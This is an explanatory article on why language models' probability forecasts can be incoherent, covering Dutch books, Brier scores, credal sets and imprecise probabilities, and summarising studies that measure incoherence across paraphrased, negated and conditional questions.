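# Credal sets or point probabilities: handling incoherent forecasts from AI systems

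## Coherence, credal sets and the overseer's three options

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an uncertain event. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce many such forecasts, and people use them to make plans. A model's forecasts for related questions are sometimes inconsistent. Suppose someone asks a model how likely a certain merger is to close this year, and the model gives 0.6. In a separate session, with no record of the first, a colleague asks how likely the merger is not to close this year, and the model gives 0.7. These add up to 1.3, which no probability distribution allows, because exactly one of the two outcomes will happen and their probabilities must sum to 1.

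Stated probabilities are coherent when a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. These two are incoherent, so the overseer (the person or organisation that uses or supervises the forecasts) has to decide how to respond. In the 1930s, mathematicians worked out what goes wrong when probabilities conflict like this. A later theory, imprecise probabilities, allows an opinion to be a range instead of a number, which gives the overseer an option that the older theory lacks.

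### The bets that lose 0.3

A ticket on A pays 1 if A happens and nothing otherwise. A forecaster who assigns 0.6 to A and 0.7 to not-A should regard 0.6 as a fair price for a ticket on A and 0.7 as a fair price for a ticket on not-A. Someone could then sell the forecaster both tickets at those prices.

| | A happens | A does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, bought for 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
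| Ticket on not-A, bought for 0.7 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Total | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A set of bets like this, which loses money for the forecaster whatever happens, is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the same arrangement with a probability of 0.51 on each side, where the forecaster pays $1.02 for a guaranteed $1. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would instead buy both tickets from the forecaster.

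Language models mostly do not bet, but people who act on their incoherent forecasts can lose money even without a bookmaker to exploit them. For example, two departments consult the same model about a merger. One then pays up to 0.6 for a contract worth 1 if the merger closes, and the other pays up to 0.7 for cover worth 1 if it fails. If both pay their maximum, they spend 1.3 in total to receive 1.

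The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, in general, stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. The result combines the Dutch book theorem and its converse, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) treats the pair as the mathematical premise of the argument that degrees of belief ought to obey the probability axioms. The converse has a short proof. If a single distribution produced all the prices, then every bet at those prices has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of them. A combination that loses in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no such combination exists.

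The other half is easier to see on a plot with the price of A on one axis and the price of not-A on the other. The outcome is the point (1, 0) if A happens and (0, 1) if it does not, and the coherent forecasts are the points on the straight segment between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.7) lies off that segment. A line (a hyperplane when there are more events) separates any incoherent forecast from the coherent ones, and its coefficients are the stakes of a Dutch book. Here both coefficients are 1, so the bettor sells one ticket of each kind. The prices sum to 1 everywhere on the segment and to 1.3 at the forecast. The difference of 0.3 is the sure loss, which is also one possible measure of how incoherent the forecast is.

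The theorem is of limited use to the overseer. A Dutch book proves that at least one of the answers is wrong but doesn't identify which. The absence of a Dutch book also proves very little, since a model that puts 0.01 on A and 0.99 on not-A is coherent even if the merger closes tomorrow.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Judging accuracy requires outcomes and a rule for scoring forecasts against them. The most common rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 always scores 0.25.

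The squaring matters. Suppose a forecaster's real opinion is p and the stated forecast is q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is smallest, at zero, only when q equals p. So the forecaster expects to do worse by stating anything other than p. A score with this property is strictly proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property, because a forecaster who believes 0.6 minimizes the expected difference by stating 1. Training or ranking forecasters by such a score rewards exaggeration.

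The Brier score also penalises incoherence directly. Probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for not-A together score 0.65 if A happens and 0.45 if it does not. The nearest coherent pair, 0.45 and 0.55, scores 0.605 and 0.405, which is lower, and therefore better, by 0.045 in either case.

By measures of this kind, the best language-model forecasters in late 2026 are roughly as accurate as the best human ones. The main running comparison is ForecastBench, which draws its questions from prediction markets and public data series. According to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, a preview of xAI's model Grok 4.20 had an adjusted Brier score of 0.102 in October 2025, and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) led the best models by 0.017. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models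 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that a fixed baseline cannot establish parity. Live competition points to a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. That gap was well within chance (p = 0.935), and a year earlier it had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Most leading systems are specialised ones built around language models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models about six months behind them and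 adds that conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") probably remain a weak point.

None of this settles whether the answers cohere. A system can have an excellent average score over unrelated questions and still give conflicting answers to related ones, because nobody has compared those answers. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that forecasting agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%". That is a practitioner's impression of agents built for forecasting, whereas many overseers will be using an ordinary chatbot in two separate windows.

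### Separate prices for buying and selling

De Finetti requires a forecaster to set one price for each ticket and to buy or sell at that price. The British statistician Cedric Smith dropped this requirement in 1961, and Peter Walley later did so at length in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Without it, a person may be willing to buy a ticket on A at any price up to 0.3, sell one at any price from 0.6 upwards, and do neither at prices in between.

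De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, set out the resulting theory. The lower probability of A is the highest acceptable buying price for the ticket (strictly, the limit below which every price is acceptable), and the upper probability is the lowest acceptable selling price. Selling a ticket on A for 0.6 is equivalent to buying a ticket on not-A for 0.4, so the upper probability of A is always 1 minus the lower probability of not-A. When the buying and selling prices coincide for every ticket, the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

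The same opinion can be described without prices, as a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The set is usually closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the whole set is the person's opinion.

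A credal set contains more information than the list of its intervals. The encyclopedia's example is an urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Blue and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, but the two probabilities sum to 2/3 in every distribution in the set, so a bet on "blue or yellow" has known odds. An overseer who records only the intervals for blue and yellow loses the information about their sum.

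Bounds can conflict, just as point probabilities can. They avoid sure loss if at least one distribution satisfies all of them. Otherwise, a bettor can combine purchases the forecaster would accept into a certain loss for the forecaster. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) shows how to check this with a linear program, a standard computation that either finds such a distribution or establishes that none exists. If the model's two answers are read as lower probabilities, at least 0.6 for A and at least 0.7 for not-A, no distribution satisfies both, because A would need a probability of at least 0.6 and at most 0.3. The vacuous forecast, the interval from 0 to 1, can never incur a sure loss because it excludes no probability, but it is useless for the same reason.

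### Natural extension, worked out on a small case

If the stated bounds avoid sure loss, their natural extension gives the tightest bounds that follow logically from them for every event, including events that nobody asked about.

Suppose a merger will close if and only if the regulator approves it and the shareholders vote for it. A model gives probabilities of 0.8 for approval and 0.7 for a favourable vote, but no one has asked it how the two are related. Let a ticket on an event pay 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and consider a package of one ticket on approval, one ticket on the vote and a debt of 1. The package is worth 1 if both events happen, 0 if only one does and −1 if neither does, so it never pays more than a single ticket on both. At the model's probabilities, the fair price of the package is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, so the fair price of a ticket on both must be at least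 0.5. It can be at most 0.7, because a ticket on both never pays more than a ticket on the vote. The model's two probabilities therefore imply that the merger closes with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7.

These bounds cannot be improved, because actual distributions reach each end:

| | Both | Approval only | Vote only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest case | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Highest case | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

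Both rows give 0.8 to approval and 0.7 to the vote. Multiplying these to get 0.56 for both would assume that the regulator and the shareholders act independently, and nothing in the model's output supports that assumption. According to the encyclopedia, the probability that any two events both happen is at least the sum of their probabilities minus 1 (or 0, if that is larger) and at most the smaller of the two probabilities.

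The answer of 0.6 for A lies within these bounds, but the answer of 0.7 for not-A implies 0.3 for A, which lies outside them. This is some reason to distrust the 0.7, if the figures for the regulator and the shareholders are reliable.

Natural extension sometimes tightens a bound that the forecaster stated. If the model had added that the merger would close with a probability of at least 0.2, its other answers would have raised that lower bound to 0.5. Writers in Walley's tradition call a set of bounds coherent only if natural extension leaves it unchanged, a stricter condition than avoiding sure loss. Nakharutai and colleagues note that the two conditions are equivalent for point probabilities.

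Natural extension fails when the stated bounds incur a sure loss, because no distribution satisfies them and the credal set is empty. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, points out that the lower bound on everything is then infinite. An overseer therefore cannot get a range from 0.6 and 0.7 until somebody decides what the two numbers mean.

### What an interval adds to a point

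A forecaster who must give a single probability will probably say 0.5 both for a coin they know to be fair and for an unfamiliar process when they know only that its chance of success lies between 0.1 and 0.9. They have good evidence that the coin's chance is a half, but they say 0.5 for the process only because they have no evidence favouring one side.

Credal sets represent the two opinions differently, and they lead to different betting behaviour. The forecaster will buy a ticket on heads for 0.45, but is not committed to buying a ticket on the unknown process at that price, since the lower probability is 0.1, or to selling one, since the upper probability is 0.9. De Cooman and Miranda describe this as the difference between indifference and indecision. A person who is indifferent between a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails will take whichever comes with an extra penny. For the unknown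 process, an extra penny is not enough to decide between the tickets, because the advantage of betting on success over betting on failure may be anything from −0.8 to +0.8.

Defenders of point probabilities reply that the missing information lies in how the probability would change with new evidence, which the encyclopedia calls resiliency. After a hundred tosses of a fair coin, one more result hardly moves the 0.5, while for the unknown process a single result should move it a lot. This is correct, and it may be enough for an overseer who will see more data. But you can't tell from the number alone how it would change, and the same bets are justified today in both cases.

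The width of an interval also should not be treated as a measure of how much evidence there is. Two equally reliable witnesses might contradict each other about a coin, one saying it favours heads and the other tails. The forecaster then has more evidence than before, but still has good reason to give a wide interval.

Several other kinds of range look like credal intervals. One is the prediction interval, which is meant to contain an unknown quantity with a stated probability, as in "the share price will be between 40 and 52 dollars, with probability 0.8". This is a range of prices, whereas a credal interval is a range of probabilities, and a forecaster with a single precise distribution can state a prediction interval.

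A distribution over probabilities differs from a credal set because it averages them into a single probability. Someone might spread belief evenly over all chances between 0.1 and 0.9 for the unknown process. Those chances average to exactly 0.5, so this distribution leads to the same bets on the next trial as a fair coin. It differs from the coin only over longer runs. For example, it gives two successes in a row a probability of about 0.30 instead of 0.25. The credal set does no averaging, so if the trials share a fixed but unknown chance, it gives two successes in a row a range of probabilities from 0.01 to 0.81.

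The spread of repeated answers is the range most likely to mislead someone who works with language models, because it is so easy to get. If a model is asked the same question twenty times, its answers may run from 0.55 to 0.65, which shows how much the output varies between runs. A model with almost no information about a subject can still answer 0.6 all twenty times. In the running example, it might always answer 0.6 to one wording and 0.7 to the other, so the two answers would remain just as incoherent even though the spread for each wording was zero.

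### Decisions without a single expected value

With one distribution, the usual advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected values, and there are several alternative rules for choosing. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. It is maximal if no single other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Interval dominance rules out an option if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. Γ-maximin selects the option with the highest minimum expected value.

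Troffaes applies all four rules to a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, with six bets on offer, one of which pays a guaranteed 2.35. Whatever the exact probability, one of the other bets has a higher expected value than the guaranteed payment, so the guaranteed payment is not E-admissible. But no single bet has a higher expected value across the whole range, so it is maximal. It is also the Γ-maximin choice. E-admissibility keeps three of the six bets, maximality four and interval dominance five. How much guidance an overseer gets from a range therefore depends a good deal on the rule, and the choice of rule needs its own justification.

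### Repair, discard or represent

An overseer who holds 0.6 for A and 0.7 for not-A can do one of three things.

Repair replaces the numbers with coherent ones close to them, such as the 0.45 and 0.55 above. This gives a single probability that can be used in any ordinary calculation, but it doesn't show that the original numbers conflicted.

Discarding means setting the answers aside, or at least giving them less weight, and relying on something else, such as a base rate, a market price or another forecaster. The rationale is that a source that contradicts itself on a simple question is probably unreliable on that question. This inference may be wrong, because a model can have good information and still handle a negated question badly.

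The remaining option is to represent the opinion as imprecise. The model's answers put A at 0.6 in one session and, in effect, at 0.3 in the other, so the overseer uses the credal set of all distributions that give A a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. This treats the two answers as the ends of a range, though the model gave neither as a bound. It preserves the disagreement but leaves some decisions unresolved.

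Which of these options is reasonable depends on why the answers clash. The philosopher Isaac Levi, writing about human belief, distinguished definite opinions that are badly elicited from opinions that stay indefinite however carefully one asks. If the model's training and context support a definite probability for the merger, and the two wordings distorted it in different directions, then repair is an attempt to recover that probability, and a range would misreport measurement error as the model's opinion. If they support no definite probability, repairing the forecasts means inventing one. The overseer cannot tell which case applies from the two numbers alone, and has to ask more questions, differently worded and logically linked, to see whether the answers scatter around a stable value or shift with the wording.

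## Testing a model's forecasts for incoherence

A test for incoherence compares a model's answers with one another, not with outcomes, so an overseer can run it as soon as the forecasts arrive, even if the events are years away. The overseer chooses logically related questions, puts each one to the model in a fresh session, and checks that the relations between the questions hold. The overseer then measures how far the answers violate those relations and compares the result with a threshold that allows for rounding and random variation.

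### Choosing and asking the questions

In the merger example, the simplest related questions are a negation ("Will the merger fail to close this year?") and a paraphrase. Others are about events the merger depends on, such as the regulator's approval. The merger cannot close without that approval, so the probability of closing must equal the probability of approval multiplied by the probability of closing given approval. Testing several relations helps because each one misses some errors. A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation and paraphrase tests but fails the multiplication test, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

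Each question needs its own chat because a model tends to give answers that fit its earlier ones in the same chat. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about groups of related events based on ForecastBench questions. They looked for different probabilities for the same event described in two ways, probabilities that should have summed to 1 but did not, and events given a higher probability than a broader event containing them. In separate chats, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and type of error. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. A test in a single chat can therefore miss inconsistencies that two colleagues would still find when using separate chats.

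Everything else in the prompt should stay fixed, including the background information, the date and the instructions. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests giving the model the same role, such as weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions, since it isn't clear that probabilities given in different roles should agree.

Some apparent contradictions come from the questions rather than the model. "Will the merger close this year?" and "Will the companies call off the merger this year?" are not complements, because the merger may still be pending on 31 December, so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 are coherent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write related questions, then used another model call to reject faulty sets, such as those in which one question's resolution criteria did not negate the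 other's. They also scored pairs of events for relevance to avoid conditional questions about unrelated events, such as the value of SpaceX if Sri Lanka's rice production grows.

Logical relations between events are easier to identify when the events are defined by numbers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked only whether stock returns would fall in certain ranges, so the logical relations followed from the ranges. An overseer can often do the same with prices, dates or quantities.

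### Three measures of the violation

Three measures of incoherence give 0.095, 0.15 and 0.21 for the merger forecasts of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for not-A. They differ because they weight small probabilities and the number of contradictions differently.

Paleka and colleagues treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated dealer that lets a trader move the price of an event and pays by the logarithm of the change. A trader who moves a price from 0.6 to p gains log(p/0.6) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/0.4) if it does not, where a negative gain is a loss. The measure is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by moving the incoherent prices to coherent ones. For the merger, the trader moves the price of A to p and the price of not-A to 1 − p. The total profit is

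log(p/0.6) + log(p/0.3) if A happens, and

log((1 − p)/0.4) + log((1 − p)/0.7) if it does not.

Raising p increases one of these profits and reduces the other, so the guaranteed profit is largest when they are equal. This happens at p ≈ 0.445, where both are about 0.095. In general, if a model assigns probability a to an event and b to its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

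Andrews and Sarkar use ordinary bets at fixed prices and measure the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake. The Dutch book against the merger forecasts made 0.3 on a total stake of 2, or 0.15 per unit. This profit always equals the distance from the model's forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, where distance is the largest difference between any of the model's answers and its coherent counterpart. For the merger, the nearest coherent forecasts are 0.45 and 0.55, each 0.15 away from the model's answer.

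A linear program finds this distance. Let π be the coherent probability of A, and let t be the largest deviation allowed from either answer. Then π must be at least 0.6 − t, and 1 − π must be at least 0.7 − t. Adding the two conditions gives 1 ≥ 1.3 − 2t, so t must be at least 0.15. With more events, the program has the same form, but π is replaced by the probabilities of each possible combination of the events being true or false.

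The guaranteed profit can't exceed the distance. If a distribution is within 0.15 of every answer, then under that distribution no ticket is mispriced by more than 0.15. Bets with a total stake of 1 then have an expected gain of at most 0.15, and a guaranteed profit can't be larger than the expected gain. By the minimax theorem, the distance also can't exceed the largest guaranteed profit, so the two are equal. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) credits this equivalence to several earlier papers, the oldest from 2002.

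The third measure is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the forecast to the nearest coherent one. For the merger it is 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. Its square, 0.045, is how much the nearest coherent pair improved the combined Brier score in either outcome.

| Probabilities for an event and its negation | Market-maker profit | Largest deviation | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.095 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
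| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 and 0.7, for each of two unrelated events | 0.191 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Of the three measures, the market-maker profit is the most sensitive to conflicts near 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.89 in one session and gives its negation 0.01 in another. The first answer implies a probability of 0.11 for the negation, eleven times the second. An insurer would care a great deal about that difference, but the other two measures score it like the difference between 0.5 and 0.6.

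The largest deviation measures only the worst contradiction, so a second one of the same size doesn't raise it, whereas the market-maker profit and the Euclidean distance grow as contradictions accumulate. The largest deviation also never falls when the overseer adds questions to a set, so two models are comparable only on the same questions. It is probably the easiest measure to use for a small set of questions about ordinary events, because it is in units of probability. The market-maker profit is better for rare events.

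Large sets of questions are hard to test in full because the number of possible combinations of outcomes grows so quickly. Ten logically unrelated events have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* describes a test that needs less computation. It checks every group of up to k events, for some small k, and reports the largest violation found in any group. It misses contradictions that appear only when more than k events are checked together.

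### Setting the threshold

Rounding alone can make a coherent forecast look incoherent. If a model rounds to the nearest percentage point, no answer moves by more than 0.005, so the largest deviation cannot exceed that amount. If it rounds to the nearest five percentage points, the limit is 0.025. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, which reduced the limit to 0.00005.

Random variation between sessions is harder to allow for because it differs so much between tasks. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) made three calls for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance in the forecasts was between responses rather than between repeated calls. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found far more variation in medical diagnosis, where the model's probabilities for a repeated question had an average standard deviation of about 0.10.

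Suppose the merger answers vary that much, and independently. The sum of one answer about A and one about not-A then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a sum of 1.1 would be unremarkable, and even 1.3 is only about two standard deviations from 1. If the overseer asks each question five times and averages the answers, the standard deviation falls to about 0.06, and a sum of 1.3 is very unlikely to be chance. So it is worth repeating the questions before concluding anything.

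Paleka and colleagues used a fixed threshold, counting a market-maker profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. That profit corresponds to giving two rival parties a combined 110% probability of winning an election. They describe the threshold as a parameter that somebody has to pick, and an overseer facing larger random variation should pick a higher one. The market-maker profit from the merger forecasts is more than nine times the threshold.

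### Ten checks and their link to accuracy

Work on language models began with simple cases. Potash (2026) reports in *Latent Coherence* that Zhu and Griffiths found in 2024 that models broke elementary probability rules for events described in the prompt. Paleka and colleagues applied the idea to real forecasting questions in December 2024.

The researchers collected 242 usable questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, generated others from news articles, and built sets of related questions for ten coherence checks. They tested forecasters based on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of related questions. Because the outcomes were already known, the researchers could also calculate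 Brier scores.

The table below uses the market-maker measure. A positive correlation means that the more incoherent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Condition | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions | o1-mini failures, platform questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
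| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as probable as A | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| And | "A and B" lies within the limits that A and B imply | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| Or | "A or B" lies within the limits that A and B imply | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
| Conditional | A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
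| Chained conditional | The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Expected evidence | A equals its average over B and not-B | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. On the news questions, better results on the negation check, which most people would try first, went with worse accuracy. An overseer who wants to learn about accuracy should therefore include conditional questions, even though they take more effort to write.

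These correlations don't prove that coherence makes forecasts accurate. They come from a small group of related models, and a generally better model will tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The same forecasters' error rates on a test of college-level knowledge also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions, and several of the ten checks correlated no more strongly than that. Making a forecaster more consistent on particular checks did not reliably improve its accuracy. The Brier scores also need some caution because they come from questions about past events. Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that information about outcomes can leak into such tests in many ways.

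### Fifteen models and one hundred stock-days

The largest study so far covers a much narrower subject. Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 stock-days. They gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns but withheld its name. They asked about the next day's return, divided by the stock's recent standard deviation, using four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one. They asked the model about each event in a separate session and collected 365,100 answers across all variants of the study.

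In one of their examples, three answers are inconsistent together, though none looks wrong by itself. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor who buys bets on the two narrower ranges and sells a bet on the full range, with a third of a unit on each, makes a certain profit of about 0.011.

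The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for most of the experiment. The guaranteed profit from its forecasts averaged 0.0021 per unit of stake. It reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six. The average is far more than rounding could produce, but it is small for most practical purposes and about one-seventieth of the 0.15 in the merger example.

Other models did much worse. Across the 15 models, average profit varied roughly a hundredfold, from 0.0021 to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Average profit also distinguished the models more clearly, with 101 of the 105 pairs differing by more than sampling error could explain, compared with 32 for the Brier score.

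The Brier scores fall in a narrow range partly because daily stock returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a normal distribution, someone who knew only the long-run frequencies of the four ranges would score about 0.205 on these 14 events, in the middle of the models' range. Better forecasters therefore had little room to stand out. Incoherence also directly worsens the Brier score, which accounts for part of the rank correlation. Several models had training data from after the forecast dates, so hindsight may have improved their accuracy scores. The result is good evidence that an incoherence test can distinguish models when outcomes can't, but it does not establish that the ranking would be the same for mergers or elections.

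The test also works when nobody can know the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The average guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 at each horizon, more than three times the average for next-day returns.

### What makes the answers conflict

Andrews and Sarkar then changed one feature of the procedure at a time, using GPT-OSS-120B. The results suggest several possible causes of incoherence that an overseer can look for.

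Repeating each question and averaging up to five answers helped only slightly. There was little randomness to remove, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

Incoherence decreased when the prompt included a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range. It increased a lot when the prompt instead told the model to make that count itself and then adjust by judgement. Naming the company caused a smaller increase, and adding a recent headline about it caused a large one. One plausible explanation is that the model starts from the same point in every session when given the counts, but adjusts differently from session to session when given a headline or asked to use judgement.

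Irrelevant remarks also increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The researchers added one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most caused a significant increase. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the requester admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had an effect. A stray number could cause incoherence by pulling every answer towards it. If an event and its complement would each have received 0.5, a pull towards 0.7 raises both, and their sum exceeds 1.

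Asking about closely related events together had the opposite effect. Incoherence fell when each query contained an event and its complement, but rose when it contained two events with little logical connection. It almost disappeared when one query contained all 14 events. Together with the single-chat results of Filbry and colleagues, this indicates that models can often produce a coherent set of probabilities when all the events are in context, but do not construct one when asked about each event separately.

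Richer logical relations increased incoherence. When the researchers added questions about two stocks jointly, the average profit rose by 0.0024, slightly more than the baseline figure. A larger set contains more chances for contradiction, so they also compared sets of equal size. The joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events in the "linked" sets but not in the "dispersed" sets. Profits were higher in the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. A model may therefore pass a test with a few simple questions but fail when the questions resemble a real plan, in which one event depends on several others.

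### Separating noise, wording and bias

The experiments above are too large for most overseers, but a smaller version can distinguish random noise, sensitivity to wording and systematic bias.

Repeating an identical question in fresh sessions measures the noise in a model's answers. Noise can make individual pairs of answers conflict even when their averages are coherent. In an example from Imel and Qi (2026), *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, the answers about A and about not-A are each 0.2 half of the time and 0.8 the other half, independently. The sum of a pair differs from 1 by 0.3 on average. Both answers average 0.5, so averaging removes the incoherence in this case.

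Comparing a model's forecasts across paraphrases measures its sensitivity to wording. Imel and Qi did this for three small open models, using 24 invented situations that each had exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that was either red or blue. They asked for the probability of each outcome and also reworded each description. The inconsistency between the two probabilities was two to ten times larger than the effect of a paraphrase. It also persisted after repeated sampling. For Llama 3.2 3B with evidence available, the discrepancy was 0.184 for individual pairs and 0.168 after averaging 80 answers per question.

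A systematic bias shows up as errors in the same direction across many questions. Imel and Qi tested Qwen3 4B on states from a simulation in which language-model agents exchange opinions, and its answers summed to 1.18 on average. The model tended to give too much probability to whichever statement it had to judge. This bias varied with the input, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. When they restored a source text that the agents had seen earlier, the average sum fell to about 0.89. On real fact-checking claims, the excess over 1 was 0.35 for true claims and only 0.02 for false ones.

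Potash provides a way to separate these components numerically. Ask each set of related questions in three wordings and record the violation for each, keeping the sign. The variance across wordings estimates the noise, which here includes the effect of rewording. Then calculate

persistent² = average of (mean violation)² − noise variance/3,

where the average runs over all sets of questions, and any negative result counts as zero. The subtraction is necessary because the mean of three noisy numbers is still somewhat noisy.

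For the merger, suppose the three wordings give sums that exceed 1 by 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34. The mean excess is 0.30 and the noise variance is 0.0016, so almost all of the violation persists across wordings. If the differences from 1 are instead −0.20, 0.05 and 0.30, the mean is 0.05 and the noise variance is 0.0625. The formula then gives a negative number, so there is no evidence of anything beyond unstable answers. An estimate from one set of questions is very rough, and a real test needs dozens of sets.

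The square of the persistent part equals the square of the average violation plus the variance of the true violations across questions. If the squared average is the larger term, the model has a common bias, and a fixed correction may help. If the variance is larger, the errors differ from question to question, and no single correction will remove them.

### The law of total probability

Potash applied this method to seven models from late 2026, using the relation that Paleka and colleagues call expected evidence. The law of total probability requires a forecast to equal the average of the forecasts for each possible case, weighted by the probabilities of the cases. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the regulator approving the merger, and 0.85 to the merger closing if the regulator approves it. The merger cannot close without approval, so its overall probability of closing should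 be 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, and a direct forecast of 0.6 violates the law.

In a typical item, the model read reports from several sources on whether a textile plant would close, along with each source's track record. Separate sessions asked for the probability of closure, the probability that a certain source was careful, and the probability of closure in each of two cases, if that source was careful and if it was careless. Every question had an exact correct answer. Potash measured the gap between the direct forecast of closure and the forecast implied by the other answers. It used log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which give more weight to differences near 0 and 1. The merger gap is 0.35 in log-odds.

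GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, at 0.37. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's estimate was compatible with zero. (The persistent figure is a root mean square, so it can exceed the average gap.) Averaging repeated answers should therefore help GLM much more than Gemini. In the models with substantial persistent incoherence, most of that incoherence varied from question to question. Longer reasoning made no detectable difference.

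The same models almost always passed the simplest checks. Their probabilities for the possible states of a source or a machine typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, even though each came from a separate session. The prompts in this experiment contained all the relevant information, which makes coherence easier than for an open question about a merger. Still, an overseer who tests a leading model only on negations may miss errors that a conditional question would reveal.

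Within every model, answers with larger gaps also tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Where the gap exceeded 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as where it was below 0.1, although two of the models had very few gaps that large. Some of this relationship is inevitable, because two conflicting answers can't both be right. But an overseer can still use the test to pick out individual forecasts that deserve a closer look.

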